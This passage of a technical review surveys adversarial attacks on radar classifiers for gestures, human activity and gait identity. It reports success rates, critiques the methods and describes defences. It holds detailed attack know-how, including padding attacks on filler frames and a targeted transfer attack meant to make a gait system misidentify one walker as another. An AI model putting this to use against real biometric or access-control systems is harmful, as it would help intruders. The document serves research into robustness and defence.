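| Different | CNN-LSTM → CNN-LSTM | 13 (0.32) | 11 (0.33) | 73 (3.94) |
| Same | 3D-CNN → ResNeXt | 35 (2.24) | 30 (0.92) | 48 (5.19) |
| Same | ResNeXt → 3D-CNN | 28 (0.24) | 27 (0.22) | 28 (5.56) |
| Same | 3D-CNN → CNN-LSTM | 35 (1.96) | 32 (0.71) | 57 (3.58) |
| Same | ResNeXt → CNN-LSTM | 38 (0.28) | 34 (0.27) | 63 (4.11) |
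| Different | 3D-CNN → ResNeXt | 30 (3.12) | 21 (0.87) | 41 (4.67) |
| Different | ResNeXt → 3D-CNN | 19 (0.22) | 18 (0.21) | 25 (5.47) |
| Different | 3D-CNN → CNN-LSTM | 26 (2.07) | 23 (0.84) | 37 (4.81) |
| Different | ResNeXt → CNN-LSTM | 24 (0.36) | 19 (0.28) | 33 (4.99) |

An attacker who knows the weights almost always succeeds against the two purely convolutional networks, with tiny changes. An L2 size of 0.79 is equivalent to changing about 40,600 of the 504,000 cells, or 8 per cent, by one grey level each. The median of 0.19 for ResNeXt is equivalent to changing about 2,300 cells by the same amount. The median L-infinity size of the white-box BIM perturbations is 0.003, which is what two steps produce. On the 3D-CNN, BIM therefore typically needed about a hundredth of the steps it was allowed.

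Transfer is much less reliable. Between the convolutional networks, attacks succeed 79 per cent of the time when the attacker knows the architecture of the 3D-CNN. Success falls to 18 per cent when the attacker uses a ResNeXt and knows neither the architecture nor the training data. That is still three times the rate that ordinary errors would produce.

When an attacker computes perturbations on the 3D-CNN, not knowing the target's architecture lowers the success rate more than not knowing its training data. BIM succeeds in 79 per cent of attempts against another 3D-CNN trained on different people, but in only 35 per cent against a ResNeXt or CNN-LSTM trained on the same people. The pattern does not hold for perturbations computed on the CNN-LSTM, which fool another CNN-LSTM in just 13 per cent of attempts. Perturbations from the 3D-CNN fool that network in 26 per cent, even though the attacker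 knows neither its architecture nor its training data. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, since each gradient takes longer to compute on a network as large as the CNN-LSTM. They conclude that the recurrent layer provides no extra security.

They also attribute the generally low transfer rates to the time limit, but the perturbation sizes give some reason to doubt this. Successful BIM transfers had median L-infinity sizes between 0.003 and 0.012, equivalent to two to eight steps. If most successes come that early, running the same attack for another second might add few more.

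Perturbation size also complicates the comparison between source networks. Successful perturbations from ResNeXt were roughly a tenth the size of those from the 3D-CNN, which Ozbulak and colleagues connect with other researchers' finding that networks with skip connections yield smaller transferable perturbations. ResNeXt's perturbations also transferred less often to the other convolutional network. The medians cover only successful attempts, so we can't tell from them whether ResNeXt would be the better substitute if the attacker made its perturbations as large as those from the 3D-CNN.

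### Why the simpler attack won

BIM succeeded more often than the more sophisticated Carlini–Wagner attack in every row of the table. Based on additional experiments, Ozbulak and colleagues attribute this mainly to the time limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches at length for the smallest perturbation, and 72 steps cover only the start of that search.

The loss function itself adds little computing time. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) tested the loss separately from the search, using 1,000 photographs per method to attack an ImageNet network. Computing 250 steps took 4.30 seconds with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 4.05 seconds with the signed gradient that BIM uses. At the same step multiplier, the signed gradient changed the label after 80 steps on average, compared with 126 for the Carlini–Wagner loss. But taking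 the sign makes each step larger, and when the researchers scaled all steps to the same total change, the signed gradient was the slowest method, at 116 steps against 95.

BIM is therefore fast because it makes larger changes overall, and the radar results are consistent with this. On the 3D-CNN, BIM's white-box perturbations had a median L2 size of 0.79, compared with 0.50 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The gap widened to 2.27 against 0.72 in transfers between 3D-CNNs. The order reverses under the L-infinity measure. BIM changes each cell by the same amount at every step, so its largest change stays at 0.003, while the Carlini–Wagner attack concentrates its changes and reaches 0.02, or about five grey levels.

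The Carlini–Wagner attack might also transfer better with more time. The image experiments showed that the gradient of BIM's loss shrinks once the source network is confident of the chosen label, so further steps do little to strengthen the adversarial example. The Carlini–Wagner loss keeps widening the gap between the chosen label's score and the next highest score until the gap reaches a margin, which Ozbulak and colleagues set at 20 in the radar tests.

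*AttackBench* (2024), a framework for comparing gradient attacks, gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes through the network, because unequal numbers can unfairly favour one method. The radar comparison instead gave the attacks equal time. That suits an attacker who must alter frames in transit, but it does not make BIM the better measure of the networks' robustness.

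### Changing only the filler

To avoid the time limit, Ozbulak and colleagues applied the idea of universal perturbations to the filler frames. This padding attack leaves every frame of the gesture unchanged, unlike later universal attacks on radar voxels and heatmaps, which alter the measurement.

It begins with a pattern $M$ of 50 identical copies of the median frame. For a gesture of $\ell$ frames $X_1,\dots,X_\ell$, the attacker builds the input

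$$\hat X = [X_1,\dots,X_\ell,\;M_{\ell+1},\dots,M_{50}]$$

so that the gesture comes first and the pattern supplies only the frames after it. The attacker then computes how the network's raw score $Z_t$ for the chosen label $t$ depends on the filler, and moves the filler in the direction that raises the score:

$$M \leftarrow M + \alpha\,K\odot\nabla_M Z_t(\hat X)$$

The mask $K$ is 1 in the three frames that have changed least so far and 0 in the others, and $\odot$ is cell-by-cell multiplication. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and selects three frames again, until the network outputs the chosen label.

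The mask spreads the perturbation across the filler frames. Without it, the changes were concentrated in a few frames and did not reliably alter the prediction. Ozbulak and colleagues also tried updating more than three frames at a time, which gave comparable results but slightly worse transfer.

The attack succeeded in 84 per cent of white-box attempts on the 3D-CNN and 74 per cent on ResNeXt. These rates are limited because some gestures leave little or no filler. Drumming and shaking last about three seconds on average, but their durations vary by almost a second. If the durations are roughly normally distributed, about a third of these recordings exceed 3.3 seconds and have no filler. The attack could not work on those recordings, which would make up about 11 per cent of the data set, so 84 per cent may be close to the maximum.

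Transfers between the convolutional networks succeeded in 25 to 68 per cent of attempts. The padding attack did better than BIM in nine of the eleven transfer tests, including those with the CNN-LSTM. The largest difference was between two CNN-LSTMs, where the success rate was 13 per cent with BIM and 73 per cent with the padding attack. The padding attack's lack of a time constraint may explain part of its advantage, but its perturbations were also much larger. In the white-box tests, their L2 size was about four times that of BIM on the 3D-CNN and sixteen times on ResNeXt.

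Even so, the changes are hard to see. In a swipe to the left with 26 filler frames, a perturbation of size 3.34 changes the filler cells by a root mean square of 1.7 grey levels. The supplement makes such perturbations look smaller than they are. To spread an L2 size of 3.45 over 30 frames, it divides by 30 and gets 0.115 per frame. L2 sizes combine through their squares, so the correct divisor is $\sqrt{30}$, which gives 0.63 per frame.

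Ozbulak and colleagues write that the attacker needs to compute the padding only once and can then reuse it, but their evidence for this is incomplete. The success rates summarise 1,000 separate optimisations, and the transfer tests vary the network. The paper gives no separate rate for padding computed on some gestures and applied to others, which is how an attacker with no time to compute new padding would have to use it.

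A similar attack on video provides better evidence of reuse. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added closing frames with a message such as "thanks for watching" to short clips and perturbed only those frames. When they computed a separate perturbation for each clip and accepted any wrong label, they fooled six networks in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. A single pattern shared by many clips fooled one network in 98 per cent of cases when it was applied to the closing frames, but in only 21 per cent when it was spread over the original frames. On another network and data set, the shared closing frames worked in only 2 per cent of cases. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, were also less dependable. On one network they succeeded in only 27 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent when the original frames were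 perturbed. These results suggest that reuse is possible in principle, but they don't show that it would work for a chosen gesture on a given radar network.

The padding attack exploits a weakness of fixed-length inputs. A network that takes 50 frames processes all 50, even when the gesture ends after 24. During training, the positions after a short gesture always contain the same median frame. Training therefore does not penalize the network for responding to other values there, and the padding can affect the prediction as real frames do.

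Designers could easily fix this weakness. Because the software knows exactly what the filler should be, it could check the received filler against a stored copy or replace it just before classification. The network could also ignore the filler frames. If the server adds the filler after the other frames arrive, an attacker on the wireless link might never see it. A system that classifies a continuous stream would be harder to protect this way, because the frames after a gesture would be real measurements of a quiet room, with their own noise.

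### Where the perturbations fall

The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, which can alter any frame, changed the frames containing the gesture considerably more than the filler frames at the end. Ozbulak and colleagues suspected that the attack concentrates on the frames most important to the classification, and they tested this in two ways.

For the frame-replacement test, they replaced a single frame of a recording with the median frame and measured how much the network's raw score for the correct label changed. They then restored the frame and moved on to the next, 50 times per recording. The frames whose replacement changed the score most were also the ones the attack had altered most. The perturbations in this comparison all came from attacks that transferred between two 3D-CNNs trained on different people.

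The other test used Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an input support a network's answer. It weights each of a layer's feature maps by the gradient of the label's score, then adds up the maps that count in favour of the label to produce a heat map for each radar frame. The heat maps usually highlighted the main part of the gesture and the cells with the most radar activity. Again, replacing the frames with a stronger Grad-CAM response changed the score most.

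Ozbulak and colleagues call both correlations strong, but they show only curves averaged over many recordings and give no correlation coefficients. All the gestures start at the beginning of the input and most end well before frame 50, so any quantity that is high during a gesture and low afterwards will produce a similar curve. The curves are therefore better evidence that perturbation is linked to gesture activity than that it is linked to the relative importance of frames within a gesture. Correlations within single recordings, with the filler left out, would test the second link.

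The replacement test also can't measure how much filler frames matter to an attacker. These frames are already copies of the median frame, so replacing one with the median frame changes nothing, and its measured importance is always zero. Yet the padding attack changes the label by altering these frames, so a frame that contributes nothing to the original answer can still let an attacker change the label, although this takes a larger perturbation.

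## 2022–2026: micro-Doppler spectrograms, from white-box failure to targeted transfer

A micro-Doppler spectrogram shows a radar recording as a single image of velocity against time, so engineers can classify it with networks designed for photographs, and attackers can reuse methods designed to fool those networks. In 2022, researchers used the weights of two such networks to make both mislabel every recording in a test set. By 2026, others were trying to make a network misidentify one walker as another of their choice, without using that network's weights.

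### White-box attacks on activity recognition

In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, first presented at a conference in 2022, Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that recognise what a person is doing. Their 1,752 recordings, from a public University of Glasgow collection, show people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same collection in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition*. They describe ten-second recordings of 20 volunteers, made by a 5.8 GHz radar with one-millisecond chirps.

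Czerkawski and colleagues summed each recording over range, applied a short-time Fourier transform and resized the result to 128 by 128 cells. The networks received the real and imaginary parts as two channels, 32,768 numbers in all, so they had access to phase as well as power. They used half of the recordings for training, a quarter for deciding when to stop training, and the remaining 438 for testing.

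The two convolutional networks, a larger Model A and a smaller Model B, labelled 86 and 89 per cent of the test recordings correctly. With full access to the weights, the attackers ran PGD for 20 steps, changed no value by more than 0.1, and aimed for any wrong label. This reduced both networks' accuracy to zero. Czerkawski and colleagues had trained the networks with added random noise as powerful as the signal, but this gave no protection. Noise had also failed to protect Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier.

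The paper does not report how the inputs were scaled, so it is hard to judge how small the 0.1 limit on changes is. If the strongest cell had an amplitude of 1, the limit would be 20 dB below the peak, which could still be far above the noise in the empty parts of a spectrogram. Czerkawski and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on features of very low power, but this depends on the unreported scale.

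Adversarial training, which includes attacked recordings in the training data, raised accuracy under PGD to 20 per cent for Model A and 40 per cent for Model B, but lowered their accuracy on unaltered recordings to 79 and 84 per cent.

### Transfer between two architectures

Czerkawski and colleagues also computed perturbations on one architecture (the source) and tested them on the other (the target). They trained each architecture in four ways: normally, with adversarial examples, with recordings shifted in time, and with both. The table gives the percentage of recordings that the target network labelled correctly. The last four columns differ in how the source network was trained.

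| Target network | Target's training | No attack | Source: normal | Source: adversarial | Source: shifted | Source: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Normal | 86 | 39 | 50 | 24 | 45 |
| Model A | Adversarial | 79 | 74 | 56 | 73 | 56 |
| Model A | Shifted | 91 | 23 | 55 | 15 | 52 |
| Model A | Both | 90 | 86 | 69 | 84 | 72 |
| Model B | Normal | 89 | 41 | 80 | 25 | 45 |
| Model B | Adversarial | 84 | 63 | 76 | 61 | 64 |
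| Model B | Shifted | 78 | 25 | 80 | 27 | 46 |
| Model B | Both | 84 | 80 | 76 | 81 | 64 |

Perturbations transferred between normally trained networks reduce accuracy by more than half. Perturbations from networks trained on shifted recordings reduce the accuracy of normally trained targets even further, to 24 or 25 per cent, possibly because networks trained this way cannot depend on a feature's exact position and so learn features that other networks also use.

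Czerkawski and colleagues interpret transfer using a theory that adversarial perturbations exploit real but fragile patterns in the training data, so two networks trained on the same data would share the same weaknesses. The table fits this theory, but every network here was trained on the same recordings. An attacker without those recordings might do worse, as Ozbulak and colleagues found for most transfers between range-Doppler networks.

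Adversarial training protects better against transferred attacks than against direct ones. Model A trained with both additions keeps at least 69 per cent accuracy in all four transfer tests, but only 32 per cent when PGD uses the model's own weights.

### Small shifts in time and velocity

The networks also made mistakes without an attacker. Czerkawski and colleagues stretched each spectrogram to 148 columns, then cropped it to 128, starting anywhere from column 0 to column 20. With the least favourable start for each recording, Model A classified 76 per cent correctly and Model B 77 per cent. For one recording of someone picking up an object, Model A favoured "sitting down" at shifts of 5, 9, 13 and 17 columns. The regular spacing suggests that Model A linked some features to fixed positions in the grid.

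The paper describes these shifts as a few milliseconds, at about 4 ms per column, or 8 ms in longer recordings. These figures are hard to reconcile with the length of the recordings. Ten seconds spread over 148 columns is 68 ms per column, so 20 columns span more than a second. At 8 ms per column, the whole input would cover only 1.2 seconds. The networks may therefore be less sensitive to small delays than the paper implies.

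Shifts in velocity had a larger effect. When Czerkawski and colleagues moved the same object-pickup pattern away from zero velocity, both networks became very confident that the person was walking. They think the networks rely too much on overall speed and too little on the pattern's shape, and point out that such a network could fail to recognise someone walking on a treadmill.

This mistake is more reasonable than it first appears. A 5.8 GHz radar with a chirp every millisecond can measure velocities between about −13 and 13 m/s. Dividing this range into 128 cells gives 0.2 m/s per cell, so the largest shift tested, ten cells, adds 2 m/s. Zhou and colleagues put normal walking speed at 1.0 to 1.6 m/s, so a person whose whole body moves at 2 m/s is probably not standing still to pick something up.

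### The cadence-velocity diagram

To remove the dependence on timing, Czerkawski and colleagues converted the spectrograms to cadence-velocity diagrams (CVDs). A CVD shows how often each velocity recurs. If a walker's foot reaches 3 m/s once every second, for example, the row for 3 m/s has a peak at 1 Hz. *Toward Unobtrusive In-home Gait Analysis Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2018) defines it as a second Fourier transform, taken along the time axis of the spectrogram separately for each velocity $k$:

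$$C(q,k) = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} S(n,k)\,e^{-j2\pi nq/L}\right|$$

Here $S(n,k)$ is the spectrogram's value at time step $n$, $q$ is the index of the cadence frequency and $L$ is the number of cadence frequencies. Delaying a repeating movement changes only the phase of the sum, which the absolute value removes, so the diagram does not depend on where in the gait cycle a recording begins. Some gait recognisers, such as the one in *Attention-based Dual-stream Vision Transformer for Radar Gait Recognition* (2021), take both a spectrogram and a CVD as input.

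The next table compares the two representations under white-box PGD, again in percentages of recordings labelled correctly.

| Network | Training | Spectrogram, no attack | Spectrogram, PGD | CVD, no attack | CVD, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Normal | 86 | 0 | 88 | 58 |
| Model A | Adversarial | 79 | 20 | 87 | 81 |
| Model A | Shifted | 91 | 4 | 88 | 54 |
| Model A | Both | 90 | 32 | 87 | 81 |
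| Model B | Normal | 89 | 0 | 85 | 27 |
| Model B | Adversarial | 84 | 40 | 87 | 80 |
| Model B | Shifted | 78 | 0 | 87 | 62 |
| Model B | Both | 84 | 35 | 88 | 81 |

Switching to CVDs reduces accuracy on unaltered recordings little or not at all, and normally trained networks now classify 58 and 27 per cent of PGD examples correctly. Transferred attacks almost stop working, with accuracy below 80 per cent in only four of 32 source-target combinations and never below 77. Czerkawski and colleagues conclude that networks using CVDs are naturally more immune to adversarial examples.

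### Does the same limit mean the same thing?

This conclusion requires attacks of equal strength on both representations, and the paper does not establish that. It does not state whether PGD changed the spectrogram and computed its gradient through the second Fourier transform, or changed the finished CVD. If PGD changed the spectrogram, the limit of 0.1 would apply to the same numbers in both experiments and the comparison would be fair. If it changed the CVD, the same limit could allow an attack of quite different strength.

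Suppose that the attacker changes the CVD directly, by 0.1 in each of the 128 cells of one row. The squared changes add up to $128\times0.1^2 = 1.28$. A Fourier transform without rescaling multiplies the sum of squares by the number of cells, so the corresponding change in the spectrogram has a sum of squares of only $1.28/128 = 0.01$. Its root mean square is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{128}} \approx 0.009$$

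per cell. An attacker who works on the spectrogram may change every cell by 0.1, which is 11 times as much. If the software instead divides the transform by 128, the advantage is reversed, and the limits match only if it divides by $\sqrt{128}$. Any later rescaling of the CVD would change the comparison again.

A weaker attack on the CVD would explain most of the evidence, because it would leave more recordings correctly labelled, transfer poorly and make adversarial training look very effective. The representation can't be the whole explanation, since Model A stays correct under PGD twice as often as Model B with the same kind of input. Repeating the attack at several perturbation limits, with the gradient computed through the transform, would show how much of the robustness is real.

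The time-shift results do not have this problem, because they involve no perturbation limit. At the least favourable shift, the normally trained networks score 85 and 86 per cent with CVDs, against 76 and 77 per cent with spectrograms. This gain follows directly from discarding the phase.

### Natural corruptions

Zhou and colleagues tested CVDs against changes that could occur without an attacker. They corrupted spectrograms in nine ways, such as adding noise, dropping or stretching segments of time, and scaling the velocity axis. For each corruption, they divided a network's total errors by those of a standard ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, so a score below 1 means fewer errors than the ResNet-18.

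On the Glasgow recordings, ResNet-18 with CVDs scored 0.49 for added noise and 0.28 for a stronger background. It did worse on most of the other corruptions, scoring 1.62 for stretched time and 2.05 for dropped columns. Its average was 1.30. On a second data set of swimmers and people pretending to struggle in the water, the average was 1.71 and the score for stretched time was 3.31. CVDs also lowered accuracy on uncorrupted swimming data from 89 to 78 per cent.

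These results are compatible with the insensitivity to time shifts. Starting a recording later leaves the cadence unchanged, but stretching the recording makes every movement repeat more slowly and moves the peaks to other columns. Zhou and colleagues add that a short clip may contain only part of a swimming stroke, and that the transform then obscures local patterns a network could have used.

The two studies may have used different transforms. Zhou and colleagues describe the CVD as reversible and free of information loss, which is true of the Fourier transform but not of its magnitude, which Czerkawski and colleagues used. Natural corruptions also differ from adversarial perturbations, so a poor score on corruptions does not refute the PGD results, though it is a reason not to recommend CVDs as a generally more robust input.

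Adversarial training was more dependable. Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with 20-step PGD and a perturbation limit of 0.1, and it made fewer errors than the standard network in 17 of the 18 combinations of corruption and data set. Its average scores were 0.73 and 0.78, and it lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on clean data. They also found that the standard network relied on background cells for some predictions, especially for the swimmers, which adversarial training may discourage.

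### A targeted attack on gait recognition

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. An attacker might want such a system to mistake Alice for Cindy in particular, perhaps because Cindy has access to a building that Alice cannot enter. An attacker without the model's weights would need targeted transfer to do this. Related work existed for other kinds of radar images. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports transfer between networks that classify time-frequency images of radar signals, and *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition* (2025) describes targeted transfer on SAR images.

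Yang and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, designed an attack on gait spectrograms called GAC-Attack. They recorded six people indoors with a pulsed radar centred on 4.3 GHz. Each person walked up to 10 m towards or away from the radar and repeated this ten times. They slid a window over the recordings to produce 4,755 one-second spectrograms, using 3,965 for training and 790 for testing.

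The experiment's seven networks took the spectrograms as colour images of the logarithm of power. ResNet50, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGGNet16 are general image networks. The other three, MSF-Net, Deform-DCGAN and MF-CNN, come from earlier work on recognising people and hand gestures by radar. Each network classified 95 to 99 per cent of the test spectrograms correctly.

GAC-Attack builds on an iterative attack with momentum, which works like BIM but adds up the gradients of successive steps to keep a steadier direction. It runs for 200 iterations on a network whose weights the attacker has. Each step changes a colour value by 2/255, and the total change may not exceed 16/255. The equivalent limit in decibels depends on the colour map.

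**Cropping.** Yang and Yang argue that networks can identify a walker mainly from the traces of the swinging arms and legs, and that different networks are likely to use the same regions. The attack therefore marks the pixels where the previous gradient was large, groups neighbouring pixels into patches and selects the three patches with the largest total gradient. For each patch, it makes a crop by keeping a rectangle around the strongest pixel and filling the rest of the picture with background. The source network processes the full picture and the three crops, and the attack combines their losses.

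The size of each rectangle depends on how widely the gradient is spread. Let $g_i$ be the share of a patch's gradient that falls in row $i$ of a picture with $H$ rows. The height of the crop, as a fraction of the full height, is the entropy of these shares divided by its largest possible value:

$$a_y = \frac{-\sum_i g_i \ln g_i}{\ln H}$$

The same formula applied to the columns gives the width.

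**Soft labels.** The usual cross-entropy loss rewards only the chosen name. Yang and Yang add a term that also takes account of how the source network ranks the other people. They average its softened predictions over clean spectrograms of the target person, which gives a probability $t_c$ for each person $c$. With $m_c$ as the network's current prediction for the altered spectrogram, the added loss is

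$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_c \ln t_c\,\ln m_c$$

If spectrograms of Cindy receive an average probability of 0.90 for Cindy, 0.08 for Bob and 0.005 for each of the other four people, the factors $-\ln t_c$ are 0.1, 2.5 and 5.3. Lowering this loss pushes down the probabilities of the four people Cindy least resembles twice as hard as Bob's, and does little to stop Cindy's from rising.

**Subtracting a non-target gradient.** At each iteration, the software also picks a random person $r$ other than the target and computes the gradient of the corresponding loss $L_r$. It scales this gradient to length 1 and subtracts it from the gradient of the main loss $L$, to move the spectrogram away from $r$ while moving it towards the target. The difference, also scaled to length 1, goes into the running sum $g$:

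$$u_i = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L_r}{\|\nabla L_r\|_2},\qquad g_{i+1} = g_i + \frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|_2}$$

**Noise and update.** Every 20 iterations, the software adds random noise $n_i$, partly along the accumulated gradient and partly at a right angle to it, in case the search has become stuck. It then takes a step and clips the result to the permitted range:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1}+n_i)\big)$$

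Yang and Yang print a plus sign before $\alpha$, but with their definition of the loss, a plus sign would move the spectrogram away from the target. Because the step uses only signs, the noise affects it only in pixels where the accumulated gradient is small.

### Success on other networks

Yang and Yang report an average targeted success rate of 35.5 per cent for GAC-Attack, 7 percentage points above Dl, the best of seven rival attacks. Other researchers developed Dl in 2024 for targeted transfer. Both averages include tests on the source network, where an attacker with the weights nearly always succeeds. Without those tests, the averages are 24.5 per cent for GAC-Attack and 17.6 per cent for Dl. Both methods do transfer, because the networks make few errors and would almost never output the target label without an attack.

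The paper's results for individual pairs of networks show where the advantage lies. The following averages, in per cent, are calculated from them.

| Computed on → tested on | Pairs | GAC-Attack | Dl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any network → itself | 7 | 99.3 | 94.0 |
| Image network → another image network | 12 | 46.0 | 28.7 |
| Image network → radar network | 12 | 15.1 | 15.5 |
| Radar network → image network | 12 | 9.7 | 2.8 |
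| Radar network → another radar network | 6 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| All transfers | 42 | 24.5 | 17.6 |

GAC-Attack is much better than Dl at fooling image networks but no better at fooling radar networks. Averaged over all 18 transfers to a radar network, GAC-Attack succeeds in 20.1 per cent of attempts and Dl in 20.2 per cent. This is surprising because GAC-Attack was designed around the structure of radar spectrograms. If its crops directed the perturbation to features that all gait networks share, it should also fool radar networks more often than Dl does.

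Similarity between networks makes a larger difference. Perturbations from ResNet50 fool ResNet18 in 71 per cent of attempts, but those from MSF-Net fool the four image networks in only 2 to 4 per cent. Nearly all of GAC-Attack's advantage in transferring from radar to image networks comes from one source network, MF-CNN. Dl succeeded on MF-CNN itself in only 64 per cent of attempts, so it may have worked badly on that network.

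The networks also had to identify people in a second data set, which contains 835 spectrograms of six people walking, running, jumping, boxing, crawling and sneaking. GAC-Attack had an average success rate of 32.1 per cent, against 28.1 per cent for the best rival, CFM, with the source network again included. If both attacks always fooled the source network, GAC-Attack succeeded on other networks in about 21 per cent of attempts and CFM in about 16 per cent. These results can't be broken down by type of network, because the figures printed for GAC-Attack on this data set are identical to those for a reduced version of the attack on the first data set.

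GAC-Attack's success also depends on the perturbation limit. At 8/255, its average success rate on the walking data, including the source network, falls to 21 per cent. If it fools the source network every time, about 8 per cent of transfers succeed at 8/255 and 33 per cent at 32/255. Adding mild noise to the finished spectrograms made almost no difference, and noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB lowered the average from 35.5 to 32.5 per cent.

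Computing one perturbation for a spectrogram covering one second of walking took from 0.8 seconds on the smaller radar networks to 4.9 seconds on DenseNet121. On most of these networks, that is too slow to alter a live stream. An attacker would also need access to the coloured picture. A colour map assigns one colour to each power level, but GAC-Attack changes red, green and blue separately, so it can produce colours that match no power level, and software could check for these.

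### Which parts of the attack help

Yang and Yang removed parts of the attack one at a time and measured the average success rate on the walking data, counting the source network in the average.

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Iterative attack with momentum only | 20.5 |
| With cropping only | 25.4 |
| Everything except cropping | 30.9 |
| Everything except the soft-label loss | 31.5 |
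| Soft-label loss without the logarithm of $t_c$ | 31.7 |
| Everything except the non-target gradient | 33.5 |
| Everything except noise | 34.5 |
| Complete attack | 35.5 |

Cropping and the soft-label loss contribute most. Without the source network, cropping raises transfer from 20.1 to 24.5 per cent. The method of choosing the crops matters less. A single crop based on the gradient of the whole picture still gave 33.9 per cent, and simple rectangles around the salient patches gave 34.0 per cent.

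The crops in GAC-Attack are also less local than their description suggests. In a picture 256 pixels high, a gradient spread evenly over 64 rows has an entropy of $\ln 64$, so the formula gives a crop of $\ln 64/\ln 256 = 0.75$ of the full height, although the gradient covers only a quarter of it. Attacks on photographs often transfer better when the attacker resizes or crops the picture at random between steps, and these crops may help for the same reason. A comparison with random crops would have tested whether the salient regions matter, but Yang and Yang did not make one.

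The soft-label loss may also work for a different reason from the one they give. They attribute its success to a finer separation of people with similar gaits, but the logarithm gives the greatest weight to the least similar people. It also keeps the gradient from fading, as that of ordinary cross-entropy does. Once the source network is confident of the chosen name, the derivative of $L_{\text{soft}}$ with respect to the target's raw score $z_t$ approaches a constant:

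$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{soft}}}{\partial z_t} \to \frac{1}{T}\sum_{c\neq t}\ln t_c$$

The temperature $T$ softens the predictions and is set to 1.5. In the example with Cindy and Bob, the constant is about −16, so the attack keeps raising Cindy's score to the end. Without the logarithm of $t_c$, the soft-label loss becomes an ordinary cross-entropy, whose gradient fades, and it adds only 0.2 points. Giving all non-target people the same weight would show whether the similarities between people contribute anything.

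### Six walkers and overlapping windows

The gait networks' high accuracy on unaltered data is due in large part to how Yang and Yang split the data. Sixty repetitions yielded 4,755 spectrograms, about 79 each, which means that many of the one-second windows overlap heavily. Yang and Yang took test spectrograms at regular intervals from the same sequences as the training spectrograms. They intended this to keep similar spectrograms apart, but a test spectrogram can still have close neighbours on both sides in the training set.

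They therefore repeated the experiment, training on the first eight groups of recordings and testing on the last two. The networks' accuracy fell from 95–99 per cent to 72–84 per cent, but the attacks succeeded more often. Average success rates, again including the source network, were 46.8 per cent for GAC-Attack, 36.7 for Dl and 31.0 for CFM. If the source network always output the target class, these averages imply transfer rates of about 38 per cent for GAC-Attack and 26 for Dl.

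Existing errors explain only a small part of the increase. The networks here are wrong 21 per cent of the time on average, so they would give a randomly chosen wrong name to about 4 per cent of unaltered spectrograms. The rest probably arises because the networks classify new walks with less confidence, so a perturbation can change their output more easily. A real system would always classify new walks, so the stricter test better represents real use, and its results suggest that the main experiment understates the success of targeted transfer.

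Even the stricter test uses the same six people, radar and walking directions for training and testing. All seven networks were also trained on the same spectrograms, which an outside attacker would not normally have. A system with hundreds of users would have many more wrong identities, and more of them would score close to the one the attacker chose. Yang and Yang do not report success for individual pairs of people, so a few pairs with similar gaits could account for much of the average success rate.

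## 2022–2024: attacks computed through the radar's signal processing

Even if GAC-Attack, the attack on gait recognition, used only colours that match a power level, it might still produce a picture that no radar signal would give. That doesn't matter if the attacker can overwrite the picture itself, but an attacker who can reach only the samples, for instance on the link between the radar chip and the processor, has to find samples that the radar's software will turn into a harmful picture. From 2022, several groups applied the perturbation to the samples instead, or to the strengths of the echoes behind them, and computed its gradient through the processing that follows.

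### Gradients through Fourier transforms and logarithms

The chain rule copes easily with a Fourier transform, because the transform is linear. Suppose that the software multiplies $N$ samples $s_n$ by a window $w_n$ and transforms them:

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w_n s_n e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$$

The network reads the magnitudes $|X_k|$, and an ordinary backward pass gives the derivative $g_k$ of its loss with respect to each of them. A small change to $X_k$ along its own direction in the complex plane alters its magnitude, while a small change at right angles only alters its phase. The gradient for the complex value is therefore $g_k X_k/|X_k|$, and the gradient for the samples is

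$$\gamma_n = w_n \sum_{k} g_k\,\frac{X_k}{|X_k|}\,e^{+j2\pi kn/N}$$

This sum is an inverse Fourier transform without the usual division by $N$, so it takes about as long to compute as the forward transform. The attacker moves each sample in the direction of $\gamma_n$ (or of its real part, if the radar records real numbers), reruns the processing and repeats, as in PGD. A two-axis map needs one such transform per axis.

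The formula contains the phase of $X_k$, although the network's input does not include it. Two recordings with identical power maps can need quite different changes to their samples, because an added wave strengthens an echo that is in phase with it and weakens one that is out of phase.

If the software takes the logarithm of the magnitudes, the derivative gains another factor of $1/|X_k|$. Adding 0.005 to a magnitude of 1 raises it by 0.04 dB, but adding it to a magnitude of 0.01 raises that by 3.5 dB. An attack that follows this gradient therefore concentrates much of its perturbation in weak cells, where the radar received almost no signal. The derivative grows without bound as the magnitude approaches zero, so the software needs a small constant inside the logarithm to keep it finite.

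Many pipelines also shrink the tensor by taking a maximum. For example, *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle* (2022) describes the range-angle views of CARRADA, a set of driving recordings, as the result of a maximum followed by a logarithm. An attacker can raise one cell of such a view by changing the tensor's value at a single velocity, but to lower the cell they must reduce the value at every velocity where it exceeds the desired level. The gradient of a maximum is nonzero only at the largest value, so the attacker can use it to find these velocities only one at a time.

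### Spectrograms that match no signal

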